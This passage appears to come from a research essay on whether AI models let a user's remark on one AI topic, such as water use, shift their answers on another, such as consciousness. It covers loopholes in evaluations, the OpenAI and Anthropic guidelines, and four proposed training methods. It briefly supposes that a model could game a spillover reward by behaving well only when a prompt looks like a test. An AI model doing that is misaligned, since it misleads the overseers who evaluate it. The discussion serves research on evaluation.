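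Suppose a model gives a 15% probability that some AI system is conscious when asked with no other context. The probability falls to 10% if the user has complained about AI's water use and rises to 20% if the user has praised AI's efficiency. These shifts are the same for Democrats and Republicans, so a test that compares the two groups would not detect them. If equal numbers of users complain and praise, the average answer is still 15%. A calibration test without such context would also miss the shifts. The first row of the table describes this model, and the other rows describe models with different faults.

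| Invented model | Neutral? | Calibrated on plain questions? | Decoupled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer on sentience after any user's remark about water | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always argues for left-wing policies, but is accurate on facts and judges each claim separately | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starts with energy figures from 2023, but responds correctly to new evidence | Yes | No | Yes |

A model can also appear neutral because it avoids answering. Wachter and colleagues collected 105 open-ended responses to each of 105 political prompts from ChatGPT 3.5, a very small Llama model, and left- and right-leaning versions of both. They concluded that the ordinary versions often avoided ideological questions rather than showing a bias. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But avoidance can hide a model's tendency to treat separate questions about AI as one package,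 just as easily as it can hide a political lean.

Calibration has a similar loophole. If half the claims in a test are true, a model that gives 50% to every claim is perfectly calibrated. It also shows no spillover and favours no party, but it is useless. Tests therefore also need to reward a model for giving high probabilities to true claims and low ones to false claims.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

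Under OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, models should be honest, which includes being truthful about what they know and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). They should also support human agency by strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that changed its answer about AI consciousness to fit a user's views on AI's water use would do badly on both. But OpenAI's definitions of the spec's five core values don't mention links between topics.

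Under a new subsection of the Spec, models should consider context carefully. Newsroom America reports that conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. This guidance is sensible, but a model could easily misapply it. If a user worries about AI's water use, the model might reasonably suggest a smaller system that uses less, but the user's worry is not evidence about whether that system is conscious.

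Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Examples about independent claims could easily have the same fault. Nearly any model would agree that AI's water use doesn't prove that it isn't conscious. It is harder to know how much to lower an estimate of AI's capability after learning that one company faked a demonstration.

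In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be balanced and accurate on contested topics and calibrated about its own confidence. It does not separately ask Claude to keep independent claims independent, though meeting those requirements might have that effect.

Both companies have also published evaluations of political bias. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation grades individual replies for faults such as voicing personal political opinions or covering only one side. Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation gives Claude matching requests from opposite sides of an issue and compares the replies. Each examines one topic at a time, so the invented model that changes its answer on sentience could do well on both. No known evaluation from either company tests whether a remark about one topic changes a model's answer on another. Adding such a test would take little work, because the companies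 could put an unrelated complaint before questions they already ask.

### Four ways to train for it

A developer could add examples with uncommon combinations of views, such as essays by people who worry about AI's water use but think machine consciousness is plausible. In the earlier invented example, 34 of every 100 writers complained about water and dismissed machine consciousness, 34 did neither, and 16 held each of the two mixed positions. Adding 18 writers to each mixed group would make all four groups equal and reduce the correlation from 0.36 to zero, but the added writers would then make up over a quarter of the total.

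No known study has tested this on opinions about AI. If a model wrote the new essays, another model trained on them might recognise their style and learn only that writers with that style hold mixed views. It could also learn the new combination as another package, held by contrarians. The training could make models worse at simulating the public, because the text would no longer reflect which opinions people tend to hold together. A company could also game this method by choosing only combinations that make it look good, such as claims that AI uses little water and is highly capable.

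*Evidence-based answers to each claim* would teach the assistant to answer from the relevant measurements and arguments. Separate teams could write the answers on each topic so that no single writer's package of views affected them all. These answers would go out of date quickly, and a model that memorised them might then ignore newer evidence. It could also learn to sound evidence-based while still taking a side. Even the dry, defensible answers in the economics experiments changed what GPT-4.1 wrote on other topics, though mixing in ordinary examples reduced that effect. Nobody has tested whether evidence-based answers make a model less likely to treat views about AI as a package.

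*Rewards for small excess spillover* would train a model directly on the test. The developer would show it a passage on one topic, ask about all four, and score the answers with something like

reward = −(error on the passage's own topic)² − (sum of the squared excesses on the other topics)

The reward needs its first term because, without it, training could favour a model that ignores the evidence. In the invented spillover table, the passage about electricity moved the answer on environmental harm by 40 points, and the excesses on the other three questions were −4, −10 and −3. If the evidence justified exactly 40 points, the first term is zero and that model's reward is −(16 + 100 + 9) = −125. A model that ignored the passage would miss the small warranted increases on the other three questions, so its excesses there would be −0.6, −6 and −0.5. Its reward would be about −37 without the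 first term and about −1,637 with it.

This proposal is also untested, and a model could score well without learning the intended behavior. Models already tend to assume that survey questions come from researchers, so one might learn to keep topics separate only when a prompt looks like a test. It might also give the right probability but still express the package through its tone or choice of examples. If the developer's warranted ranges were wrong, the reward would train the model to ignore real connections. To detect such problems, someone other than the developer should hold back some passages and question formats from training.

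*Limits on shared features* would restrict the parts of a network that several topics share. Researchers have tested only this one of the four methods against spillover, and the tests covered politics in small models. When Zhang and colleagues froze neurons that mattered for all their political topics, spillover fell but most of it remained. To apply the method to AI, researchers would first need to train critical and enthusiastic copies of a model on each of the four questions and find the neurons that differ between them. Some of those neurons might represent useful ideas, such as the scale of computing, which does connect capability with energy use. Freezing them could make a model worse at reasoning about both. Training could also recreate the package elsewhere in the network.

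Work on consciousness claims suggests that side effects are hard to predict. Kim and colleagues report that, when their study began, suppressing claims of consciousness made all their models worse at reasoning about other people's thoughts, but that the effect changed with each new release. A developer who trains for decoupling should therefore test every new version for side effects on topics far from AI.

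Training models to base their answers on evidence is probably the best place to start. It doesn't require agreement about which links between claims are warranted, and it would make a model more accurate even if the model turned out not to treat these questions as a package.
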